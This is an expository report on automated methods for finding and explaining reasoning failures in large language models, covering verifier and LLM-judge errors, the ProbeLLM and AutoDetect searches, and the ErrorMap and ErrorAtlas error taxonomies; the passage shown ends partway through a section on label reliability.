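# Automated discovery and explanation of reasoning failures in large language models

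## What counts as a reasoning failure and as an explanation of one

Researchers working on automated discovery and explanation of reasoning failures build programs that look for questions a language model gets wrong through faulty reasoning, and that then describe the fault in words a person can check. The work lies between benchmarking, which measures how often a model answers correctly, and interpretability, which studies how a model arrives at its output. Every method in the area raises the questions of whether the failures are real and whether the explanations are true.

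A large language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of one. To answer a question, the network computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one and adds it to the text, and the network runs again on the longer text. Most current models write out some working, called the chain of thought, before the final answer. Its main purpose is to improve results, as Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues note in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026). Each written step becomes input for the next, so an early mistake can carry through to the end. The chain of thought may not match the computation that produced the answer, a problem covered in a later section. The target model is the model whose failures a researcher is looking for.

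### Grading an answer

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, usually with a reference answer for each. A verifier decides whether the target model's answer is right. The verifier may be a program that extracts the final answer and tests whether it equals the reference (an exact check), a person who reads the response, or an LLM judge. An LLM judge is a second language model that judges the response given the question and usually the reference answer.

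Exact checkers mostly err by rejecting right answers. In one case from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), the checker rejected a model's answer of 0.028672 because it required a fraction, although the number equals the reference answer, 448/15625. Over 500 mathematics problems, that checker wrongly rejected 52 answers and wrongly accepted none. An LLM judge on the same problems wrongly rejected 81 and wrongly accepted 168. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, found that exact checkers elsewhere also tend to reject right answers. On average, they recognize 86 to 93% of right answers in mathematics, but only 35 to 58% on general science questions.

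An LLM judge's reliability depends heavily on the model. In *KCSAT-ML* (2026), GPT-5 as judge agreed with exact matching on 99.31% of some 70,000 runs, though the questions had whole-number answers, which are the easiest to grade. An audit in *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) found that a strict algebraic checker and a small LLM judge erred in opposite directions. When a frontier model was the judge, most of the answers that it accepted and the checker rejected were correct. Unlike exact checks, however, LLM judges can approve a response with no content. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Llama-3-70B approved single symbols or stock opening phrases about 81% of the time. Adding more judges helps only to a limited extent because their mistakes coincide. By one estimate in the same survey, nine frontier judges are equivalent to about two independent ones.

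### Five ways to lose a mark

A model can be marked wrong on this invented problem for at least five reasons: *A crate holds a gross of eggs. A cook uses a quarter of them on Monday and half of the rest on Tuesday. How many eggs remain?* A gross is 144, so 108 eggs remain after Monday and 54 after Tuesday.

| Source of the lost mark | What the model writes | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning failure | A gross is 144. A quarter plus a half is three quarters, so one quarter remains. | 36 |
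| Missing fact | A gross is 120. After Monday 90 remain, after Tuesday 45. | 45 |
| Misread question | A gross is 144. The cook uses 36 on Monday and 54 on Tuesday. | 90 |
| Formatting fault | Correct working, but the exact check looks for digits. | fifty-four |
| Wrong reference answer | Correct working, but the answer key has 36. | 54 |

Only the answer of 36 comes from a reasoning failure in the narrow sense. The model has the facts and has understood the question, but it adds the quarter and the half even though they refer to different amounts. In the last row, whoever wrote the answer key made the same mistake, so a model that reasons badly would be marked correct.

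These distinctions are harder to draw in real responses. One way to separate a missing fact from a reasoning failure is to supply the fact and ask again, as *FinEval-KR* (2025), a test of financial knowledge and reasoning, does. If the model is told that a gross is 144, the answer of 45 should change to 54, while the answer of 36 should stay the same. This method is imperfect because the added fact also hints at what matters in the problem.

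Researchers also disagree about how to classify arithmetic slips. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) groups mathematical errors with factual errors, separate from failures of logic. *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (2025) puts slips such as 3 × 7 = 22 in their own category and reserves "reasoning" for faults like inferring "if B then A" from "if A then B". Counts of "reasoning errors" from different papers therefore can't be compared without checking their definitions. This report counts an arithmetic slip as a reasoning failure because the model has what it needs and still takes a wrong step.

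A wrong final answer alone does not establish a reasoning failure under any scheme. The labelling rules in *AlphaDiana* (2026) require the annotator to point to the incorrect statement or inference.

### Failure cases and failure modes

A failure case is one input on which the target model's answer or reasoning is wrong. A failure mode is a recurring kind of failure, described in words, that covers many failure cases: "adds fractions that refer to different amounts" would be one. Automated methods mostly start from a simpler quantity, the failure indicator. For a question x, an answer y and a reference answer r, let V(x, y, r) be 1 if the verifier accepts the answer and 0 if it rejects it. The failure indicator is then

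F(x) = 1 − V(x, y, r),

so it equals 1 when the verifier rejects the answer and 0 otherwise.

F records a verdict, which may be mistaken. Suppose the target model answers a share p of the questions correctly, and the verifier rejects a share b of the right answers and accepts a share a of the wrong ones. The share of questions with F = 1 is

p·b + (1 − p)(1 − a),

and only the second term consists of wrong answers. Let the verifier reject 10% of right answers and accept no wrong ones. If the model is right on 500 of 1,000 questions, the search turns up 550 apparent failures, of which 50 (9%) are spurious. If it is right on 950, the search turns up 145, of which 95 (66%) are spurious. The better the target model, the more of its apparent failures are mistakes by the verifier. Wrong reference answers have the same effect.

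For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists audited questions from six benchmarks. Of 308 apparent errors, they attributed 194 to faulty questions or reference answers, 95 to the grader and 19 to the model. In one grader error, the program awarded zero for a rope tension of P/(3√6), although this equals the reference answer, √6P/18. The model's 6% share of the errors is not typical, because for four of the benchmarks the audit covered only questions on which a grader had rejected every attempt by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, and such a sample contains disproportionately many faulty questions. Automated searches for reasoning failures also select persistent failures, so they are prone to the same bias.

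Some real errors remained after the corrections. In a problem about an exploding projectile, all four attempts made a reasoning error by applying a center-of-mass argument to the places where the fragments landed, although the fragments can land at different times. In another problem, the model correctly found three factors, 48, 16 and 128, but reported the sum of their reciprocals when the question asked for the sum of the factors. This is closer to misreading the question, though the model is certainly at fault.

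The indicator can also miss faulty reasoning. Suppose the model calculates a quarter of 144 as 34, leaving 110, and then half of 110 as 56. The two errors cancel, and it reaches the right answer, 54. Yeadon and colleagues collected 237 solutions to hard physics questions and found 24 with a correct final answer and an error in the reasoning. The argument for the answer itself failed in only two of these. In the others, the model repaired the error, or the error was in a side remark or a number that did not affect the result.

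### Three kinds of explanation

Suppose the answer of 36 is a confirmed failure case. Someone who asks why the model gave it may want any of three explanations, all of which may be true at once.

An explanation can describe the inputs that cause failures, such as problems that take fractions of successive remainders. This description predicts how the model will do on new questions, so the results can refute it. A researcher can write a batch of problems that fit the description and a matched batch that differ only in the suspect feature, for example by stating the number of eggs used on Tuesday as "54" instead of "half of the rest". If the model does equally well on both, the description is false. A description that fits every known failure may also fit hundreds of questions the model answers correctly, and a method that examines only failures will not detect this.

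**The first wrong step in the reasoning** is, in the egg problem, the sentence that adds a quarter and a half. Yeadon and colleagues define it as the earliest numbered step in which the model commits to a false claim, whether or not the final answer depends on it. A narrower term, the decisive step, means the earliest wrong step that causes the final failure. Neither step has to be where the error becomes visible, which is the central point of *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026). If the model had checked its answer to the egg problem, it would have found a contradiction several lines after the error: 36 remaining eggs imply that 72 were used on Tuesday, which is not half of 108.

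A claim that a step is the first wrong one is false if that step is correct or an earlier one is wrong. A claim that a step is decisive also fails if the model still reaches the same wrong answer after someone corrects the step and lets it continue from there. People often disagree about which step is wrong. In a pilot study by Yeadon and colleagues, pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was correct and 86% of the time on whether the solution contained an error, but they named the same step only 43% of the time. When the researchers gave seven LLM judges a false reference answer described as certified, the share of sound solutions the judges flagged as faulty rose by 58 percentage points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the judge placed the supposed error in the middle of the reasoning. A wrong answer key can therefore lead a judge to report an error in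 a sound solution and give a false explanation of it.

One kind of explanation identifies **the part of the network that produced the error**. A language model is a stack of layers. For each token, the network keeps a long list of numbers, and each layer reads from this list and adds its results to it. Within a layer, attention heads carry information between positions in the text, for instance from "the rest" to "half", and other components transform the numbers at each position. The numbers the network computes for a particular input are its activations. An intervention changes the input or the activations to test whether the error changes. In one such intervention, activation patching, the researcher copies an activation from a run on one input into the same place in a run on another and measures the effect on the output (*MURANO*, 2026).

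An explanation of this kind might name a few attention heads that link "half" to the whole crate. Interventions can test whether those heads are necessary for the error (it disappears without them) and sufficient for it (copying in their activations produces it). If disabling them changes nothing, or has no more effect than disabling other heads, the explanation is doubtful, though it may still be right because other components can sometimes compensate for the disabled ones. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, warn that such accounts are often incomplete, since several mechanisms may produce a behavior together. Most methods for tracing the responsible components explain the choice of a single token, so a mistake that develops over pages of reasoning is much harder to trace.

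Any kind of explanation can be persuasive but wrong. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) separates plausibility, or how convincing people find an explanation, from faithfulness, or how accurately it reflects what produced the output. Researchers can't observe faithfulness directly, so they use substitutes. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses prediction, on the grounds that seeing a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's answers to related questions. This is a useful minimum requirement, but an explanation can meet it without identifying a cause. For example, "the model fails on long problems" may predict failures well even if length only correlates with the actual cause.

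### A classification made by hand, and the case for automation

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026), the fullest survey of known failures, was compiled by hand from published papers. It classifies failures by the type of reasoning involved and by the type of failure. The reasoning can be informal (everyday and social judgment), formal (logic, mathematics, code) or embodied (reasoning about the physical world). Fundamental failures come from a model's architecture or training and appear across many tasks, limitations are specific to particular applications, and robustness problems occur when a small change that should not matter alters the answer.

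In one of the survey's examples, a model was told that Alice has four sisters and one brother, and was asked how many sisters the brother has. It answered four, leaving out Alice. In another, GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother but, given her name, could not name her son. Most of the examples come from models of GPT-4's generation or the one after, so the survey is a better guide to the kinds of failure that occur than to what the newest models get wrong.

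To Song and colleagues, a reasoning failure is any response that departs markedly from expected logic, relevance or factual correctness, which would include the missing fact in the egg problem. Their categories also overlap, since they list cognitive biases as both fundamental failures and robustness problems. Calling a failure "fundamental" makes a claim about its cause, which a list of wrong answers cannot establish. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the root causes of several failures are only partly understood, including failures to combine facts that a model handles well individually.

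Reasoning failures usually come to light when someone notices a simple question that trips a model, and others then build a larger test around it. This depends on a person having the right hunch. Benchmarks cover more ground, but their scores show only how often a model fails, not why. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) starts from this complaint. Reading the failed answers by hand would supply the reasons, but it needs experts and the results age quickly. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) uses an automatic pipeline to build its test of whether models recover from a bad first step, because hiring mathematicians to mark the first wrong steps would have been too expensive to sustain. The pipeline was also meant to make it possible to build another test once new models solved this one, which was expected to happen before long.

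## Searching for new failures with generated questions: ProbeLLM

A benchmark can reveal failures only on the questions it contains. To find others, researchers have a language model write new questions, test the target model on them, and use the results to decide what to ask next. *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, ICML) presents a system that does this and then describes the failure modes in words.

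### AutoDetect and SEA

*AutoDetect* (Cheng, Lu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier system based on school examinations, gave GPT-4 three roles. As the Examiner, it divided a task such as mathematics into categories and then into narrow topics. As the Questioner, it wrote five questions on each topic and then ten more, one at a time, using the target model's earlier scores to try to write questions it would score lower on. As the Assessor, it read the low-scoring answers and suggested further topics, which the Examiner could accept or reject. GPT-4 also wrote the reference answers and graded the target model's answers from 1 to 10, with 3 or less counting as an error.

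The yield is the share of a search's questions that the target model gets wrong. AutoDetect's average yield ranged from 21.5% for Llama-3-70B to 69% for Llama-2-7B. Some failures are easy to confirm. Mistral Large, for example, gave the largest angle of a triangle with sides 7, 24 and 25 as about 82.8 degrees, although 7² + 24² = 25², which makes it a right angle. Others are harder to judge. One faulty question asked for a Python function that turns a set into a list in the set's original order, but Python sets have no order. Cheng and colleagues fault Claude 3 Sonnet's reply for listing duplicate elements when it created an example set, but Python drops duplicates.

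Three annotators checked 150 items and found 98% of the questions reasonable but only 87.3% of the reference answers correct. Cheng and colleagues also warn that the method has trouble with target models as strong as the model running the search. Repeated runs had similar yields but found different problems.

A later search method, SEA, looks only for gaps in knowledge. Song, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base*, had GPT-4o write multiple-choice questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. When the target model fails more than half of the questions on a paragraph, SEA tests paragraphs with similar content next. The target models' error rates rose substantially over 20 rounds of SEA on all four models compared, but barely rose when paragraphs were picked at random. This is good evidence that knowledge failures cluster in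 similar content, so finding one helps to find others.

### How ProbeLLM decides what to ask

ProbeLLM begins with questions from an existing benchmark. It runs the target model on them until it has collected a set number of failures, which become the starting points of the search.

From there, the program grows two trees of tested questions. Each node holds a question, its reference answer, the target model's answer and the verdict. A node's children are new questions that a language model, the question writer, generated from that node. One tree is for broad search, which Huang and colleagues call Macro. The program groups the questions asked so far by topic, shows the writer a typical question from each group and tells it to find a different topic. The other tree is for local search, called Micro. Here the writer makes small changes to an existing question, such as replacing a name or rewording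 a sentence. The *Core Concepts* page of ProbeLLM's documentation gives the example of turning "What is the capital of France?" into "Name the capital city of France."

At each step, the program has to choose between the two trees and then find a place in the chosen tree to add a question. It makes both choices with the same rule, which comes from Monte Carlo tree search, a technique best known from game-playing programs. Let N(v) be the number of questions the program has tried from node v or its descendants, and E(v) the number of those that the target model failed. For a node v whose parent is u,

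score(v) = E(v)/N(v) + β·√(ln N(u) / N(v)).

The first term is the observed failure rate. The second is a bonus for nodes with few tries, scaled by the exploration weight β. The program moves to the child with the highest score and repeats this until it reaches a node with room for another child.

Suppose the program has visited a parent 20 times and β is 1. Child A has 6 failures in 10 visits, and child B has 1 in 2:

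- A: 0.6 + √(ln 20 / 10) ≈ 0.6 + 0.55 = 1.15
- B: 0.5 + √(ln 20 / 2) ≈ 0.5 + 1.22 = 1.72

The program chooses B, even though its failure rate is lower, because two visits are too few to estimate that rate well. If the model answers the next two questions from B correctly, B has 1 failure in 4 visits and its score falls to about 1.13. A's score has by then risen to 1.16 because the parent has more visits, so the program returns to A. With β at 0, it would have stayed with A from the start.

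### Writing and grading a question

The writer can search the web for facts, run Python for calculations, or reword an existing question. If its code fails, it receives the error message and can retry up to three times before the program discards the question. According to the ProbeLLM documentation, a model again chooses between web search and Python, then writes a short reference answer from the output. The target model then answers the question, and an LLM judge compares its answer with the reference. The judge is supposed to be strict about facts and lenient about wording.

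These tools should prevent many mistakes, but the reference answer still depends on one model's interpretation of the evidence. Python will do the arithmetic correctly, but the model may give it the wrong calculation. In the egg problem from the previous section, a writer that misunderstood "half of the rest" could have Python compute 144 × (1 − 1/4 − 1/2) and get an incorrect reference answer of 36.

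### From failure cases to failure modes

After the search, ProbeLLM sorts the failures into groups. For each failure, GPT-5.2 describes how the target model's answer differs from the reference answer. ProbeLLM joins this description to the question and converts the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. It includes the description to group failures by what went wrong, since embeddings of the questions alone would mostly group them by subject. A clustering program then finds dense groups of embeddings and leaves out those that fall outside them.

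To describe a large cluster, an LLM receives a few failures from the cluster's center and several from its edge. Each edge failure comes with a near miss, the most similar question that the target model answered correctly. For example, the version of the egg problem that gives Tuesday's eggs as "54" could be a near miss. If the model answers it correctly, the successive fractions are a more likely cause of the original failure than, say, the word "gross". Near misses therefore help prevent descriptions that are too broad. For small clusters, the LLM receives only the failures.

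One of the resulting failure modes concerns database design. When asked to design a library database without redundant data, the target model created a table linking authors to books but also kept an author column in the book table, which stores the same fact twice. Anyone who knows databases can confirm this fault. But the description also includes a root cause, which "appears to be" matching against common templates without checking the rules, and nothing in ProbeLLM's procedure tests that. The question also has many acceptable answers, although Huang and colleagues say they limit the search to questions with well-defined answers.

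Another failure mode involves chains of operations on 32-bit numbers. According to its description, an error at one step makes all later steps wrong, and the model also assumes how undefined functions behave. If the questions didn't define those functions, the question writer is partly to blame. The paper's example omits the actual operations and numbers, so readers can't check.

### What the runs found

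Huang and colleagues tested 12 target models. The starting questions came from five benchmarks: MMLU (academic subjects), SuperGLUE (language understanding), MBPP (short Python programs), HellaSwag (everyday situations) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). Each model received 100 generated questions per benchmark, 500 in all. GPT-5.2 wrote these questions in the main experiment.

Yields ranged from 31% for GPT-oss-20B on questions grown from SuperGLUE to 90% for Llama-3.1-8B on those from MBPP. Many of these failures may not be reasoning failures in the narrow sense, because ProbeLLM does not separate a missing fact from a bad inference. For four of the models, Huang and colleagues also clustered the failures on the original benchmarks:

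| Target model | Average yield | Clusters from ProbeLLM | Clusters from the original benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80% | 19 | 4 |
| Ministral-14B | 65% | 18 | 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59% | 11 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 42% | 10 | 4 |

For Llama, both sets of clusters contain about 240 failures, so the larger number of clusters is not simply due to more failures. But the way ProbeLLM writes questions could by itself produce many small clusters. Local search makes close variants of a failed question, which land near each other, so a cluster of a dozen failures may contain one failure in a dozen wordings. Broad search deliberately moves to distant topics, where new clusters can form.

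Huang and colleagues mixed equal numbers of benchmark failures and ProbeLLM failures, clustered them, and found that few clusters contained both. They conclude that ProbeLLM finds failure modes that the benchmarks miss. However, the embedding includes the question, so differences in topic and style between generated and benchmark questions could alone put the failures in separate clusters. A more direct test, discussed in a later section, is whether a method recovers known failure modes.

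The ProbeLLM paper also reports a correlation of 0.864 between a model's average yield and its number of clusters, and infers that models with more errors have more diverse failures. The correlation is weak evidence for this, because every model answered 500 questions, so a higher yield means more failures, and a clustering program will usually find more groups in 400 points than in 200. Llama had 400 failures and 19 clusters, while DeepSeek had 209 and 10, which is about 21 failures per cluster for both. The number of clusters doesn't always rise with the number of failures. In a separate comparison, two Mistral models had 16 clusters each despite yields of 81% and 57%. Drawing the same number of failures from every model before clustering would test whether weaker models really fail in more ways.

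The paper's "noise rate" is the share of failures that fit into no cluster, and so belong to no failure mode. It does not measure bad questions. Across the five models with reported rates, it ranged from 31.7% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 50.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The clusters also depend on the settings of the clustering program. Huang and colleagues took pairs of failures that shared a cluster under at least one setting and measured how often they did so across all the settings. The average was between 55% and 82%, depending on the target model. They call the clusters largely stable, which seems generous at the lower end of that range.

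ProbeLLM is cheap to run. Writing, answering and grading a question cost between 5 and 10 cents on average, so a run of 500 questions costs less than $50.

Five computer science students checked samples of the output. They judged 93.6% of the questions answerable, 96.4% unambiguous and 93.6% of the reference answers correct, though the paper gives no sample size. They agreed with the LLM judge in every case, which shows that the judge reliably compares answers with references, but not that the references are correct. Given four failures from one cluster and one from another, they picked the odd one out 93.3% of the time, against 20% by chance, though they may often have recognized it by its topic. They also rated the descriptions 4.3 out of 5 for "faithfulness", which measures whether a description fits the failures shown, not whether it identifies their cause.

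With Llama-3.1-8B as the target, ProbeLLM's average yield was 80%, against 50% for AutoDetect and 41% for PAIR, a method designed to find prompts that get past a model's safety training. But Huang and colleagues built their own version of AutoDetect, which began with ordinary benchmark questions and stopped after three rounds, while ProbeLLM began with questions that Llama had already failed. ProbeLLM's higher yield might come as much from its starting questions as from its tree search. Huang and colleagues present the comparison with AutoDetect as a point of reference.

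### Yield and prevalence

The search looks for difficult questions and writes more of them when it succeeds, so a yield of 80% for Llama-3.1-8B measures how well the search finds failures, not how often the model gets people's questions wrong. The prevalence of a failure is how often it occurs in the questions people actually ask, so it depends on what they ask. Suppose the target model fails half of all questions about 32-bit operations, and 2 in 1,000 real questions are of this kind. A search that generated only such questions would have a yield of 50%, while the prevalence of the failure would be 1 in 1,000.

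The two can differ widely even within one subject. AutoDetect's yield for Claude 3 Sonnet in mathematics was 43.8%, although the model scored above 90% on GSM8K, a benchmark of school word problems. Both figures can be right because AutoDetect concentrated on weak spots such as geometry. ProbeLLM does not take the steps needed to estimate prevalence, which are to sample real questions, find those that fit a failure mode's description and measure how often the model fails them.

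Yields are also a poor way to rank models, because the search adapts to each model and they do not all answer the same questions. ProbeLLM's yield was 75% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 29% for GPT-5.2. The newer model is certainly better, but these yields can't be compared like scores on the same test.

### When the reference answer is wrong

Suppose the target model is right on 95 of 100 questions and 3 in 100 reference answers are wrong. The judge flags the model's 5 wrong answers, and also 95 × 0.03 = 2.85 right answers that conflict with a wrong reference. Of the 7.85 flagged failures, about 36% are false. This is the same effect as that of verifier errors in the previous section. If the model is right on a share p of the questions and a share e of the references are wrong, the false share is

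p·e / (p·e + 1 − p).

This assumes that wrong references are equally common on easy and hard questions, and that the model's wrong answers never match a wrong reference.

In ProbeLLM's human checks, 6.4% of references were wrong or doubtful. If this rate holds for every target model, fewer than 2 in 100 of Llama-3.1-8B's flagged failures are false, but about one in six of GPT-5.2's are. These error rates are tolerable for a first look at a model's weaknesses, but they would rise with stronger target models unless the references also improved.

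An adaptive search can further raise the share of flagged failures that are false, because it generates more questions on topics where the judge flags more answers. Suppose the model is right 95% of the time on two topics, but 3% of the references are wrong on one and 30% are wrong on the other, perhaps because the web sources are poor. The judge flags about 8% of the answers on the first topic and 34% on the second. The selection rule uses only these rates, so it sends most of the questions to the second topic, where 85% of the flagged failures are false. Local search can also make false failures look like a consistent failure mode, because a model that misread a source when writing one reference may well misread it again for a reworded question.

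Huang and colleagues prove that local search finds a second failure with probability at least 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ if each of n independent variants fails with probability at least q. For q = 0.3 and five variants, this lower bound is 83%. The proof assumes that failures lie close together, which can be true because of a repeated error in the reference answers just as well as a real weakness in the model.

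The starting questions can also introduce errors, because ProbeLLM keeps the ones that the target model "fails", which can include questions whose reference answers are wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) measured how strongly this kind of selection favors wrong labels, using 50,000 images that people had relabeled. Overall, 11.1% of the original labels were wrong, but among images for which none of the 66 image classifiers predicted the original label, 61% were. The selection kept about a fifth of the mislabeled images and less than 2% of the correctly labeled ones. The exact numbers won't carry over to text, but the same bias affected the physics audit in the previous section.

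Errors of this kind also spread from one dataset to the next. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traces errors in later benchmarks, sometimes repeated across many generated variants, to reasoning errors in GSM8K and faulty answer keys in MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (2026) reviews benchmarks for machine-readable output and reports substantial errors in the reference outputs of every one.

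Some of ProbeLLM's results seem to come from wrong reference answers. Huang and colleagues repeated the search with two other question writers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the older, weaker Llama-3.3-70B. GPT-5.2 failed 32% of Claude's questions but 46% of Llama's. Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 31% to 56%, while Ministral-8B, the weakest of the four target models, rose only from 55% to 61%. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that ProbeLLM works with any writer, but it would be odd for a weak writer to be so much better at finding strong models' weaknesses. Wrong references explain the pattern more simply, since they raise the failure rate most for models that are usually right. Llama may also have written vaguer questions. Separate human checks for each writer would help settle this, but the paper reports only overall figures for its checks.

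In the main experiment, GPT-5.2 wrote the questions, judged the answers and described the errors. If it has learned something false, it can write a question about it, mark a correct answer as wrong and then explain the supposed mistake. Web search and Python reduce this risk, and the ProbeLLM code lets users choose models from different companies to write the questions and judge the answers. A model also checks new questions for validity and rates its confidence in each reference answer, so users can drop the doubtful ones. These last two checks are weaker, because a model that misinterprets a question may still be confident in its answer.

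A stronger safeguard is to have other models answer each question without seeing the reference. Qi and Wang (2026) did this in *When Repair Accuracy Misleads*, with image questions they had generated from existing annotations. In a hand check of 100 apparent failures by one model, 45 were real errors, 37 had wrong labels and 18 were ambiguous. Three LLM judges then answered each question from the image alone, and a failure was kept only if the majority agreed with the stored label. This removed 36 of the 37 wrong labels but also a third of the real errors. The test somewhat favored the procedure, because Qi and Wang had tuned it on the same 100 cases. In a search like ProbeLLM, losing real errors would matter most on the hardest questions, where the judges are likely to make the same mistake as the target model.

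## Sorting the errors of existing benchmark runs: ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas

ErrorMap, a method from IBM Research, Stanford and MIT, sorts the thousands of wrong answers in existing benchmark runs, so it doesn't have to write questions to find failures, as a search like ProbeLLM does. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues used ErrorMap to build ErrorAtlas, a general list of the kinds of errors that language models make.

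### From a wrong answer to a category

ErrorMap works in two stages. In the first, an LLM judge (gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI) reads one wrong answer at a time. It also receives the question, the reference answer if there is one, and up to three other models' answers that the benchmark marked correct. These correct answers are most useful when the reference is only a number or a letter, because they show the judge a full solution. The judge lists what a correct solution needs and checks the wrong answer against each item, quoting the relevant passage. It then identifies the first major error that led to the wrong answer, summarizes it in a few sentences and gives it a short label.

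In the second stage, an LLM receives a batch of up to 500 labels, with the number of times each occurs, and proposes at most 25 categories. It revises the list with each further batch, reviews the final version for overlaps, and then assigns each label to one category or to "other". ErrorMap can repeat the procedure within each category to produce subcategories. This stage uses only the short labels, so a vague label can put an error in the wrong category even if the judge's summary was right.

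In one of the paper's examples, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite answered a problem from Omni-MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. The task was to solve a³ + b³ + c³ = 2001 in positive integers. The solutions are 10, 10 and 1 in any order, so the reference answer lists three triples. The model assumed a was the largest number and tried a = 12, 11 and 10. It found the solution and wrote down all three orders, but gave only (1, 10, 10) as its final answer.

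The judge listed six requirements and found that the model had met three by showing that no number exceeds 12, fixing an order and finding the solution. It found two others partly met, because the model never tried values of a below 10 and reported only one of the three orders. It found the sixth unmet, because the model did not conclude that no other solutions exist. The judge labeled the error "Incomplete solution set", and the paper uses the case as an example of the category "missing required element", which covers answers that leave out something they should contain.

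The label fits both the unfinished search and the unfinished list, but only the unfinished list made the answer wrong. If a is the largest number, a³ is at least 2001/3 = 667, so 9 is the only value left to try. The other two cubes would then have to add up to 1,272, and the larger would have to be 9³ = 729. That leaves 543, which is not a cube. The model therefore missed no solutions by stopping at 10, and adding the two missing triples to its last line would have made the answer correct. The judge's summary mentions both faults without separating them. Someone who saw only the label could easily conclude that the model had failed to find the other triples.

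### What ErrorAtlas contains

To build ErrorAtlas, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues took the results of 83 models on 35 datasets and sampled about 10% of each model's failures on each dataset. They used ErrorMap to sort these failures, about 7,000 in all, into 17 categories. The datasets cover mathematics, science, medicine, tables and code. Fourteen of them belong to one benchmark for function calling, in which a model issues commands to other software.

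The most common category is "missing required element", at 15.6%, followed by "specification misinterpretation" (11.5%) and "logical reasoning error" (9.1%). Ashury-Tahan and colleagues argue that researchers have neglected missing elements, but some of the cases in that category are doubtful. When asked what the drug Tasmar contains, GPT-4o named the active ingredient and described the drug's use. The judge faulted it for omitting the inactive ingredients. The reference answer lists 13 of them, but the question doesn't make clear that the person wanted the full list.

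The order of the categories is also uncertain. The counts for three of the benchmarks include 947 logical reasoning errors, or 13% of the entire sample, which is more than the 9.1% reported for all 35 datasets. If both figures come from the same sample, the published percentages can't be simple shares of it. They may be averages over datasets, which would give a small function-calling test as much weight as a large mathematics benchmark. Another list in the paper, also described as running from most to least common, puts logical reasoning errors first.

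### Are 44% of the errors really not about reasoning?

The three benchmarks are MMLU-Pro, GPQA (difficult science questions) and Omni-MATH, all of which developers use to test reasoning. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that about 44% of the errors on them have little to do with reasoning and are more technical. Their counts give this figure if four categories count as reasoning:

| Category | Errors | Share | Counted as reasoning |
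|---|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning error | 947 | 35% | yes |
| Computation error | 613 | 22% | no |
| Incorrect identification | 317 | 12% | yes |
| Missing required element | 209 | 8% | no |
| Specification misinterpretation | 173 | 6% | yes |
| Counting or enumeration error | 148 | 5% | no |
| Answer selection error | 114 | 4% | no |
| Incomplete reasoning | 91 | 3% | yes |
| All others | 132 | 5% | no |

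Computation errors make up half of the 44%, so if an arithmetic slip counts as a reasoning failure, the share of other errors falls to 22%. Slips could arguably be kept separate, since a model with a calculator can avoid them, but the description of this category also includes "faulty derivations". In one example, a model had to count the regions into which nine planes divide space. According to the judge, it used a formula for planes in general position, meaning that they meet in no special way, although these planes did not qualify. Using a formula whose conditions don't hold is faulty reasoning by almost any definition. The judge attributed the model's answer of 166 to this formula, but the explanation is incomplete, because the standard formula, (n³ + 5n + 6)/6, gives 130 for nine planes.

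The four "reasoning" categories have the opposite problem, because they include misread questions. The 44% is a reasonable warning that a low score on a reasoning benchmark can have causes other than poor reasoning, but the exact number depends on which errors count as reasoning errors.

### Comparison with an analysis by experts

In *MMLU-Pro* (2024), experts had already examined 120 randomly selected errors by GPT-4o. They attributed 39% to reasoning, 35% to missing knowledge, 12% to calculation and 4% to misunderstanding the question. The remaining 10% had other causes, including wrong reference answers (2%).

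ErrorMap produced five categories for the same benchmark: factual errors, incomplete answers, logical reasoning errors, mathematical mistakes and misinterpreted prompts. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found that the distribution of GPT-4o's errors was similar to the experts', except that two of ErrorMap's categories correspond to one of the experts' and ErrorMap has no "other" category.

Similar totals are weak evidence that the individual labels are right. If the experts and the judge each attribute 39 of 100 errors to reasoning, they may have chosen the same 39 or entirely different ones. With only 120 errors, the experts' 39% also has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. Comparing the two labels for each of the 120 errors would have been a much better test.

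The lack of an "other" category matters because neither ErrorMap's five categories nor ErrorAtlas's 17 include wrong reference answers. The judge can leave the diagnosis blank if it finds no error, and Ashury-Tahan and colleagues expect this to remove most answers wrongly marked as failures. But the judge sees in its prompt that the benchmark marked the answer as incorrect, which may lead it to find an error where there is none, as false reference answers led the judges to do in Yeadon and colleagues' study.

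LLM judges may also miss bad questions even when they have a category for them. In *On the Limits of Scale* (2026), a study of models that take both images and text, three people checked 127 apparent errors and, by majority vote, attributed 15.7% to ambiguous questions or bad reference answers. GPT-5.4 attributed 2.6% to these causes, and Claude Opus 4.6 attributed 10.5%. The real gap is probably smaller, because the people's sample deliberately included extra questions that one of the LLM judges had flagged. The LLM judges' percentages seem to come from a larger set, since they don't correspond to whole numbers out of 127.

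### How well do the labels hold up?

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues report that the categories cover 95.2% of the errors. High coverage is easy to achieve, since a single category called "wrong answer" would cover 100%.

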